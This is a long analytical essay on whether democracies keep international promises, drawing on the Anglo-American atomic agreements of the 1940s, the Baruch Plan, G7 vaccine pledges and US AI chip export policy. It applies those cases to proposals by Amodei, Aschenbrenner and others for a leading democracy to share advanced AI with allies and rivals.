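The case fits the argument that elections weaken promises, but does not prove it. American support fell after each of two elections. However, North Korea's cheating gave the Bush administration a reason to stop that it might not otherwise have had, and we can't observe what Bush would have done if North Korea had fully complied.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran comes closer to that test. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that his successor could revoke it. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Because American politics is open, Iran had accurate warning that the agreement might not last, as Lipson would expect, but the warning did not make the promise more reliable.

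Libya's bargain was much vaguer. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Bush responded that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations". The parties signed no treaty, and no legislature voted on a guarantee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, so Libya received much of what Western leaders had offered.

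In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and in March the United States, Britain and France began air strikes. None of the three countries had the same leader as in 2003. The House of Commons supported the operation by 557 votes to 13. NATO's campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed Gaddafi in October.

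North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament deal a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Western governments could answer that they had offered better relations in exchange for weapons, and had never promised to tolerate attacks on civilians. The words they used favour that reading. But a ruler who gives up weapons programmes wants to know whether he will be safer, and Gaddafi could reasonably have taken "secure" as some assurance that he would be. His programme was still years from producing a bomb in 2003, so keeping it might not have deterred anyone in 2011.

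These cases suggest that promises to allies have more domestic support than promises to rivals. An ally often has supporters inside the promising country, such as military officers who work with its forces, companies that trade with it, and voters who sympathise with it. Hardly anyone in American politics stood to gain from North Korea's reactors, and almost nobody in the British parliament wanted to defend Gaddafi. A leader may win votes by breaking a promise to an unpopular regime. The audience cost could then be negative, and elections would weaken the promise even if voters generally wanted their country to keep its word.

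Systematic evidence on rivals comes mostly from other kinds of agreement. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) studied ceasefires after wars between states since 1946 and found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle disputes. She mainly studied which terms make a ceasefire last, not whether democracies keep ceasefires better than autocracies. But former enemies have little reason to trust each other, so her result suggests that how an agreement detects and deters cheating should matter to a rival at least as much as whether its partner is a democracy.

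## Case histories of promises to share technology

Governments have promised to share powerful technology far less often than they have promised to fight. The closest precedent for a promise to share AI is Franklin Roosevelt's promise to Winston Churchill during the Second World War that the United States would work with Britain on atomic energy. Within a year of the war's end, Britain was no longer getting most of what it thought Roosevelt had promised.

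### The wartime bargain on atomic energy

Britain's atomic bomb project was ahead of America's at first. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. In October Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work, but Churchill did not reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that its early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to offer in a merger. That winter the Americans cut back what they shared, the British stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the exchange ended.

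Roosevelt and Churchill restored atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. Churchill gave up any claim to the commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A joint Combined Policy Committee would oversee the work.

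Britain then sent many of its best atomic scientists to the United States and gave up hope of building its own bomb during the war. The United States supplied most of the money and all the large factories. This arrangement made sense in wartime, but it left the Americans with the engineering knowledge. Britain would therefore need the promise most after the war, when the Americans no longer needed its help.

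Over the next fifteen years the two governments wrote down what they would share in five different ways:

| Text | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, August 1943 | Full exchange on scientific research, and case-by-case arrangements for designing and running large plants |
| Hyde Park aide-mémoire, September 1944 | Full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both sides agreed to end it |
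| Memorandum of November 1945 | "Full and effective cooperation", without a definition |
| Modus vivendi, January 1948 | Exchange in areas chosen by the Combined Policy Committee, as far as national laws allowed |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, July 1958 | Exchange of information on weapons, and the sale of a submarine reactor |

Only the text from Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park clearly extended military cooperation into peacetime. Under *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, collaboration was to continue "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Hardly anyone in Washington knew about it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British representative raised the document that June, American officials could not find their copy. Somebody had apparently filed it with naval papers, thinking tube alloys had to do with ships.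 Churchill supplied a photograph of the British copy.

### Truman's refusal

The president refused to share plant designs more than three months before he signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The usual account, however, is that Congress broke the promise by passing the Act.

In November 1945 Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, signed a short memorandum with Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, and Mackenzie King of Canada. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. American officials worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Talks in the Combined Policy Committee broke down in April 1946.

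Attlee wrote to Truman that "full and effective cooperation" could not mean less than a full exchange of information. Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build a plant after the war. He said nobody had told him that the 1945 memorandum was supposed to change this, and that if they had, he "would not have signed" it. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, prints part of this letter and summarises Attlee's long reply, which argued that Quebec had not ruled out sharing plant designs and that British scientists had gone to America confident that their country would benefit from what they learned there. Acheson's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) records the Canadian ambassador telling him that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on what the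 1945 memorandum meant.

Truman had a good case on the Quebec Agreement. The agreement tied arrangements for large plants to finishing the bomb as early as possible, and its preamble referred to "the present War". A longer memorandum that British and American officials signed in November 1945 also limited full cooperation to basic scientific research. His case on Hyde Park was much weaker. "Full collaboration" in developing atomic energy for military purposes can hardly exclude the plants that make the explosive, and the two sides had not agreed to end it. The passages Truman printed from his letter discuss Quebec and the 1945 memorandum, but not Hyde Park.

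The United States did not do what its president had told an ally it would do, so by the ordinary standard it broke the promise made at Hyde Park. A defender of Truman could argue that the Hyde Park text merely recorded a conversation between two leaders, and that it said collaboration "should" continue, which is weaker than "shall". Those points might carry legal weight.

Changes of government contributed to this, though not quite in the way one would expect from the argument about elections. Truman belonged to Roosevelt's party, had been his vice-president, and took office because Roosevelt had died. The American copy of the promise he inherited was missing. The countries still cooperated on uranium, and Attlee complained that the Americans were more willing to cooperate when they benefited.

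### What secrecy did to the promise

The McMahon Act then made the refusal law. The bill was mainly about whether civilians or soldiers would control atomic energy, and early versions placed fairly few restrictions on scientific information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and it emerged that a British physicist had passed secrets to it. Congress tightened the bill, which the Senate passed by voice vote on 1 June and the House later passed by 265 votes to 79. Once the act took effect in January 1947, officials could not give Britain restricted information about atomic weapons, and some British scientists lost access to papers they had written.

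Most of the legislators who voted for the Act did not know that Roosevelt had promised anything. Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, according to Hansard (1954), the record of debates in the British parliament. He later told the House of Commons that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." Churchill's speech also quoted a public statement in which McMahon regretted that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements when it drafted the law.

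McMahon may have been too generous to his colleagues. When a congressional committee learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb. They pressed Truman to end the veto but did not try to restore the sharing. In July 1949 most of the committee still opposed giving Britain information on how to make a bomb, according to Papers Past's *U.K Canada And A-Bomb*. In a poll that September, 72 per cent of Americans agreed that their country should not share its atomic secrets with England. Had Roosevelt's promise been public, keeping it might have lost a president more political support than breaking it.

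So openness might not have saved this promise, but Britain would probably have learned earlier how little it was worth. If Congress had had to approve the terms in 1945, it might have insisted on narrower ones or rejected them outright, and Britain could have planned accordingly. A smaller promise could have been more useful to Britain than the large one Congress had never seen, because Congress would already have accepted it.

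Secrecy also stopped Britain from complaining. In 1951 Churchill asked Truman for permission to publish the Quebec Agreement, but Truman appealed to him not to, and he complied. Publishing it without American consent would have broken faith with the country whose help Britain wanted. The UN Charter created a legal difficulty too, because it requires members to register their treaties. In 1946 American officials objected that any agreement changing the Quebec terms would have to be reported, which they thought would embarrass them while the UN was discussing international control of atomic energy.

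The British government had hardly been more open. Hansard records Churchill telling parliament on 13 April 1954 that because the agreement was secret, ratification "did not arise" in either country. In the same exchange, he accepted that the War Cabinet had heard that there was some agreement but not what it contained. Herbert Morrison, who had sat in that cabinet, said that those entitled to know had known, then had to correct himself in a personal statement, also recorded in Hansard.

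There was a good reason to keep the agreement from Congress in 1943, since a debate there would have told Germany about the bomb. That reason no longer applied by the end of 1945, when the whole world knew about the bomb and Congress was debating who should control it. In 1954, Churchill thought Attlee should have made sure that Congress saw the agreement. Attlee asked how he could have known that the American government had not told its own senators.

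### What brought sharing back

By late 1947 the United States again wanted something from Britain, because it was short of uranium and Britain had accumulated about 3,200 tons under an arrangement that split new ore equally. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, a draft of his testimony to the congressional committee on atomic energy, Lovett (1948) wrote that the United States would receive the Belgian Congo's entire uranium output for two years and much of the British stockpile. Britain would also give up its veto over the use of the bomb, one of the wartime provisions that Lovett called "embarrassing".

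In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, within the limits of the McMahon Act. Lovett thought that even this exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor", since the Americans stood to learn more than they shared. The British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their uranium. They changed their minds after the Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if the American bomb programme slowed down.

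The new arrangement was a modus vivendi, an interim understanding that Lovett's lawyers thought did not need the Senate's approval. Britain agreed to let it replace the Quebec Agreement, but did so after more than a year without the help it had asked for, and gave up its best bargaining chip. Arneson reports that the United States was afterwards more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

Britain had already decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. President Eisenhower wanted to share more. According to Hansard, Churchill told parliament in July 1954 that he and Eisenhower agreed on the benefits, and he mentioned the president's proposals to amend the Act. Congress allowed only modest changes that year. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, which alarmed Americans about their technical lead. In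 1958 Congress let the president share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own atomic weapons, and Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

Britain therefore regained access largely by showing that it could manage without it. If it had relied on Roosevelt's promise and built nothing, it would not have met the condition that Congress set. The wartime collaboration still helped, because British scientists came home knowing a great deal about how to make a bomb, and no law could remove that knowledge. They had gaps, for instance in working with plutonium metal, but did not have to start again.

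The 1958 agreement has lasted much longer than the wartime ones. In 2024 the two governments amended it to remove the expiry date on its main provisions. Congress had changed the law to permit the agreement and had a chance to object before it took effect, the text was public, and each side had information useful to the other. Openness may have helped the agreement last, but the United States also had far more to gain from a nuclear-armed Britain in 1958 than in 1946, and we can't tell from one pair of countries which mattered more.

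### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was closing off information to Britain, the United States was proposing to put its atomic programme under international control, with the Soviet Union as a partner. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to seek control in stages, starting with an exchange of scientific information and ending with inspection. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reports that leading senators objected that this order would have the United States release too much before any real safeguards existed.

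Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the UN's atomic energy commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working properly, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

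Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out how to supervise the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In the commission's vote at the end of December, ten members supported a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Press' *Atomic Energy Control* (1947), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes Soviet delegates refusing to help write working papers the following summer because the papers were based on Baruch's plan.

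Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then decided the controls were inadequate, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and revealed the location of its plants. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would destroy its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

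Rivals can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing the exchange into small steps. If one side gives up a tenth of its weapons each time the other opens a tenth of its sites to inspection, neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. But some steps can't be made small or reversed. Inspectors can't make a plant's location secret again after finding it, and a scientific method gives no leverage once the other side has learned it. The United States, by contrast, could have rebuilt destroyed bombs fairly quickly, because it would have kept the knowledge and, until the authority took them over, the factories.

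The Soviet Union had reason to doubt the last step. Baruch could not bind the Senate, which would have had to approve any treaty, and Soviet officials could see Congress pass a law that same summer against sharing with America's closest ally. They might have refused anyway. Stalin may never have considered accepting inspection, and the Soviet bomb project, which had received American designs from spies, was well under way and tested a bomb in August 1949.

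The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan, so neither broke a promise over it. A rival can rely very little on an offer that takes effect only when the stronger party is satisfied.

### Vaccine doses

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, made a promise at a summit in Cornwall in June 2021 that is unusually easy to check. By then, its members had vaccinated a large part of their own populations against COVID-19, while most people in poor countries had received no vaccine. They promised to share at least 870 million doses directly over the next year, and aimed to deliver at least half of them, or 435 million, by the end of 2021.

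The United States gave the most doses. The White House counted more than 400 million donated by late January 2022 and more than 500 million by that May. In June 2022 the G7 reported that its members had together provided more than 1.1 billion doses since the Cornwall summit, comfortably more than they had promised. At about the same time, campaigners said the G7 had delivered only about half of what it had promised. Both claims could be right, because the campaigners were measuring against roughly 2.1 billion doses, which included later pledges that were not yet due.

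The count also doesn't show when the doses arrived or whether countries could use them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. UNICEF, which handled much of the delivery, reported that poor countries had turned down more than 100 million donated doses that December alone, mostly because the doses were about to expire. A health service that needs months to organise a vaccination campaign may have to refuse doses that expire within weeks, even though they count towards the total.

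India, also a democracy, halted most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when a wave of infections overwhelmed its hospitals. The international scheme for poor countries had planned to get much of its early supply from an Indian manufacturer, and those deliveries did not resume until November. The G7, by contrast, made its promise after its own emergency had eased. It delivered the number of doses it had promised, but they were doses its members increasingly did not need.

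The G7 countries were more willing to donate Covid-19 vaccines than to share the means of making them. The American government said in May 2021 that it supported waiving patents on the vaccines, but Germany and Britain resisted. The World Trade Organization agreed on a narrower waiver in June 2022, when doses were no longer scarce. A country that receives a product but cannot make it has to rely on its supplier again the next time.

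### American chips and AI models

Much of the American record on sharing AI consists of changes in policy that broke no promise to another country.

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that set each country's access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy them almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not. Most of the rest, including Poland and several other NATO members, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the most capable models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

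Poland and the European Commission objected. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. That July it published a plan to promote exports of American AI to allies instead. Neither administration broke a commitment, because the NATO treaty contains no commitment to supply chips, and the eighteen favoured countries had only a privilege under a domestic regulation, which any later administration could repeal. But a government that had planned its data centres around the rule would have seen American policy change completely in four months.

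The agreement with Britain looks more like a promise. The United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, and agreed to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The deal created no legal obligations and was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the United States had suspended it out of frustration with the trade talks, including disputes over British food standards and a tax on digital services.

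If the trade talks had really stalled, the terms of the deal allowed the United States to suspend it. The United States had effectively kept the right to use cooperation on technology as leverage in other disputes. Britain could still reasonably be disappointed, since it had announced the deal as a major achievement and the trade disputes had little to do with AI. But unlike in 1946, it could read the condition beforehand and complain in public afterwards.

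American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction more than once. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. That summer it reversed the decision in return for a 15 per cent share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and a rule the following month let officials consider applications case by case.

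The United States had not promised China chips, so its restrictions did not break a promise, and relaxing them did not create one. Japan and the Netherlands, both American allies, are in a less comfortable position. At American urging, they restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2023, which meant lost sales for their companies. The United States had not publicly promised to keep its own chips out of China in return. When it began to allow more of them in, the two allies could not point to a broken promise, although they had borne part of the burden of the policy it was loosening.

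Access to the models themselves depends more on companies than on treaties. In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing. Later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. This gave Britain a valuable early look at what the models could do, but it did not include permission to use them for defence or research. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement without the American government breaking its word. Where a company restricts a powerful model to selected users, an allied government needs the company to consent and the American government not to forbid the export, so a promise from only one of them does not guarantee access.

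## Which findings apply to a promise to share advanced AI

No government has promised to share AI powerful enough to make its owner militarily dominant. Several people close to the industry think a leading democracy should, and their plans work only if other states believe the promise, or at least act as though they do.

### What the proposals promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known proposals for sharing advanced AI. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

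He gave fuller terms in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their approval of new medicines, and defend each other against adversaries' AI. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Democracies would therefore receive these benefits immediately, while China would have to change how it governs before it received any of them as a member.

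Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed rivals more directly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), then promise China and other adversaries that it would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

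According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essays, he modeled the alliance of democracies on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Britain fared badly under that agreement, so the comparison might not reassure an ally.

Amodei now wants AI development to slow down, but he still wants democracies to lead it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. That would mean an agreement between rivals still in the race, whereas in 2024 he had expected adversaries to come round after losing it. Yet he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI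 development* reports. In a second part, published on 30 November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

His company, Anthropic, also wants the lead to be large. Its *2028 AI leadership* argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now, and that this lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

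*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, proposes sharing some power over the most capable systems as well as the benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how a country could share access to AI systems, part of the money they earn, or resources such as computing power.

### Why a rival might refuse

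The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He thinks it would harm American security whatever one's politics, since nobody yet knows how to control AGI and the winner of the race might have nothing left to share. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another and the two end up in an arms race neither wanted. This objection bears more directly on the promise, because the coalition offering China benefits would also be working to keep chips out of China, and Chinese leaders would have to decide which policy better revealed the coalition's intentions.

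Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. State newspapers often write this way about American proposals, so the quote is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think.

Aschenbrenner's own reasoning gives a rival better grounds to doubt the promise. He thinks a treaty to limit superintelligence would be unstable, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. In his plan the leader already has that advantage, so nobody could punish it for breaking its word. He also writes that anyone with such power would struggle to resist "the terrible temptation" to use it, but his guarantee of non-interference requires the leader to resist it.

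He notes that the United States once offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and calls this the only path shown to work. The offer probably did limit the number of nuclear states, but the United States didn't always deliver what it promised. In 1963 it agreed to supply enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 Congress passed a law restricting nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and in 1982 France took over the supply. The United States had good reason to object to the test, but India had built the power station relying on a promise whose terms Congress later changed.

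### How much trust the offer needs

A rival can have good reason to stop its own AI programme even if it isn't certain that the leader will keep its promise to share. Suppose that continuing the programme is worth 50 to the rival, because it might catch up and can bargain in the meantime. Stopping is worth 80 if the leader shares as promised, but only 5 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the leader keeps its word, the rival should stop when 80p + 5(1 − p) is more than 50, which means p must be above 60 per cent.

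If the rival has fallen so far behind that continuing is worth only 10, it should accept even if p is as low as 7 per cent. Aschenbrenner's timing therefore makes agreement easier. But a state in that position would accept almost anything, as Thieu did in 1973, so its acceptance would not show that it trusted the leader. The leader would also have less reason to make a generous offer.

The most dangerous time may be earlier, when the rival can see that it is losing but can still do damage. Aschenbrenner expects a big incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before that enemy's lead becomes irreversible. In Fearon's account of war, a state likewise fights now because it doesn't believe that a growing neighbour will keep to a deal. The evidence on democracies' reliability matters most at this point, because a promise with a 60 per cent chance of being kept might prevent an attack where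 one with a 30 per cent chance might not.

### Promises from a state that has pulled ahead

Leeds found that, before 1945, states were more likely to break their alliance commitments in war if their power had changed since they signed. A state that promised to share AI and then took a commanding lead would be in this situation. It might sign while it needed chip-making equipment or diplomatic support, but it would have to do most of the sharing after it had become much stronger.

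Aschenbrenner's late offer doesn't avoid the problem, because he expects the lead to keep growing. He thinks economic growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, its share would rise from 25 per cent to almost 30, a relative increase of 18 per cent. In their peacetime study, Leeds and Savun counted even a 10 per cent change in a member's share of world power as a shift, though they did not measure power by output alone.

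Leeds's data end in 1944, but their age is not a good enough reason to dismiss her finding. Leeds and Savun, using data that run to 2001, found that shifts in power also made alliances more likely to end early. It is still reasonable to hesitate before applying Leeds's result to AI, because her data include few democracies and concern decisions about war.

A better objection is that Leeds and Savun counted states that grew stronger together with states that grew weaker. A weakened state may break a promise because it no longer has the means to keep it, which is part of what happened to France in the 1930s. An AI leader would easily have the means to share but less reason to. If weakened states were responsible for most of the effect, it would be a poor guide to how a richer and stronger state behaves. The results also don't show whether democracies resist the temptation to break a promise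 better than autocracies do. They are a good reason to expect a promise to share AI to become less reliable as the lead grows, but they don't show by how much.

### Sharing is not war

Sharing AI need not get anyone killed, and this is the best reason to think a democracy might keep a promise to share it even if it would break a defence pact. The argument that elections weaken promises depends on how heavy the burden of keeping them is. In the simple model of turnover used earlier, every elected successor honoured a treaty if the burden was light enough. Voters should also be less forgiving of a leader who refused to make a small sacrifice, since in Xu and colleagues' experiments they were more forgiving when a promise was a heavy burden to keep.

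The sacrifice could be very small compared with the gains. If AI raised a country's national income from 100 to 150, giving away 1 per cent of the new total would take 1.5 of the extra 50, or 3 per cent of the gain.

But governments also break promises that cost them little. The Trump administration dismantled the main American aid agency in 2025, although foreign aid came to well under 1 per cent of national income. A sharing agreement has to survive every budget and every new AI model, whereas a defence pact may never require a decision about war. If the agreement has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

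How much the leader sacrifices also depends on what it shares. It can give away medicines or money and keep its lead, much as the G7 countries donated vaccine doses that they increasingly did not need. Giving a rival its newest models, or the chips to train similar ones, would mean giving up some of that lead. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A government that believed this would see sharing the technology itself as close to disarmament. The comparison with war is therefore encouraging for promises to share benefits, but much less so for promises to share capability.

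Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference requires no payment. States usually find it easier to stay out of a war than to join one, and a divided government's tendency to do nothing would help keep this promise. But a president can order a covert operation without a public vote, and advanced AI might make one easier to carry out and harder to trace.

### Allies can expect more than China can

The evidence that democracies are reliable is strongest for promises between democracies. Gaubatz and Reed found that alliances between democracies lasted longest, and Lipson confined his main argument to bargains between constitutional democracies. This is somewhat encouraging for Japan or Germany if the United States promises to share AI with them. But a long-lasting alliance is better evidence that the promise will stay in force than that the United States will deliver what it promised.

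China can draw much less reassurance from this evidence. Leeds's result for wars before 1945 covered promises to any kind of partner, but it did not hold up in the data that run to 1991. If it had, it would give China some reason to trust a democracy more than another autocracy, since an independent court or legislature can uphold a treaty with an autocracy as well as one with a democracy. Leeds and Savun found a lower rate of breach among democracies, but their method can't show how democracies treat autocratic partners.

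Even a good estimate for alliances between democracies and autocracies would not fully apply to China, because those autocracies were mostly on friendly terms with the democracies they signed with, whereas China would be relying on its main rival. North Korea and Iran had few supporters in American politics, and a president could gain politically by ending the deals with them. American politicians already have reasons to look tough on sharing AI with China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan pressure in Congress for stricter controls on chip exports.

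These findings give China little reason to trust the United States more for being a democracy, though they don't show that democracies are especially likely to cheat autocracies. China would do better to ask what any great power would do in the same position, and which terms of the agreement the United States could break without consequences.

### What elections and secrecy could change

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. If the Trump administration had promised another country a share of American AI in 2025, and keeping that promise required money or a change in the law, it would now depend on legislators who might have had no part in making it.

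A public legislative vote on a promise to share AI might help, although Leeds and Savun found no fewer breaches of ratified treaties in their mixed sample of democracies and autocracies. In two past cases, Roosevelt's atomic promise to Britain and Nixon's assurances to South Vietnam, many legislators did not know about commitments that later needed their support. A vote would at least show partners early whether the promise has that support.

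The public might pay more attention to an AI agreement than to most treaties. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. One of Gartzke and Gleditsch's concerns about democracies is that organised groups can obtain promises the public has not noticed. More public attention would make that harder. But attentive voters may also want to keep the benefits of AI at home, and the legislature might then approve a smaller promise or none.

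Voters can punish a breach only if they can recognise it, and a leader could break a promise to share AI without anyone outside noticing. A partner can count vaccine doses or payments, but it can't easily tell whether the model it receives is the best one the leader has. A leader could share a two-year-old system, describe it as advanced, and keep most of its military advantage.

Amodei's first step towards a slower pace might help. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each leading AI company, with access much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. If their remit were wider, they could also confirm to foreign governments which models the company was using internally. An ally might accept their word, but China would probably want its own inspectors, and an American company would have strong security reasons to keep them out.

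A partner must also consider whether the leading democracy will remain one. Leeds found that states were more likely to break their promises if their way of making policy had changed. Amodei worries that AI could make a sudden seizure of power possible, for instance if automated forces obeyed unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough to wield the power AI would bring. If AI weakened Congress and the courts while the country's lead was growing, its partners would lose the domestic protections they had relied on just as they came to depend more on the promise.

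### While the leader still needs its partners

Today no country can build the most advanced AI by itself. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and their makers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands and Taiwan therefore have leverage if the United States breaks a promise to them. Britain had similar leverage in 1948, when the United States wanted its uranium.

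The alliance studies don't measure this kind of dependence directly. Leeds found major powers less reliable than minor ones in wartime, but Leeds and Savun found that treaties between a major and a minor power were less likely than others to end in breach. Both findings can be true because a major power may keep a convenient treaty in peacetime and still fail to help a small ally in a war. The peacetime result is somewhat reassuring for a small supplier, since a promise to share AI would fall due in peacetime. But in the alliances studied, the major power often still had a reason to want the minor one as an ally, such as a base or a border.

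AI could remove those reasons. Aschenbrenner expects it to automate labour and rapidly multiply robot factories, which might eventually let the leader make what it now must import. Amodei's coalition would have the Netherlands and Taiwan share equipment and chips freely with other members from the start. They would give up something scarce in exchange for benefits that would mostly come later, much as Britain sent its scientists to America before securing access to the factories.

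### Designs that need less trust

Delivering some of the benefits early greatly reduces how much the rival has to trust the leader. In the example above, the rival needed a 60 per cent chance that the leader would keep its word. Suppose that half the promised benefits, worth 40, arrive before the rival stops its own programme. If the leader then breaks the promise, the rival is left with 45 instead of 5. It should accept if 80p + 45(1 − p) is more than 50, which is true when p is above about 14 per cent.

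The leader then has a problem too, because the rival could take the 40 and continue its programme. The rival would end up with 90 instead of the 80 it would get by keeping the deal. Dividing the exchange into small steps, with an inspection at each, would limit this risk. Fortna's study of ceasefires offers some support for building such checks into the agreement, although ceasefires are only loosely comparable.

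It also matters what a partner would have left if the sharing stopped:

| What the leader shares | What the partner keeps afterwards |
|---|---|
| Access to a model on the leader's computers | Only the work it has already done with the model |
| Payments | The money it has already received |
| Chips in the partner's own data centres | The chips, until they become outdated, unless the leader can disable them remotely |
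| A copy of a model's weights | A working model that gradually falls behind |
| Joint research and training | Whatever its own scientists have learned |

Money is easy to count, but it stops when the leader stops paying. Knowledge is much harder to take back. Britain's atomic scientists returned home and helped to build a British bomb. An ally that relied on American AI would be safer with some chips, a recent copy of the model and engineers who could run it than with a promise of more online access. The ally would still need new versions of the model, since Aschenbrenner thinks even two years could make a vast difference in capability.

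A share of control is only as good as the partner's ability to enforce it. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a formal veto over the use of the bomb, but the United States held the bombs and later negotiated an end to the veto. A partner's veto over a powerful AI system would be more credible if the system could not run without equipment in the partner's territory.

Public ratification is worth having as well, even if the legislature insists on promising less. A narrow promise that specifies which models and how much computing power a partner will get, and by when, is easier to enforce than a general promise to share the benefits of AI. The agreement could also cover trade, since alliances with non-military clauses ended in a broken promise less often. That may be only because friendlier states signed them.

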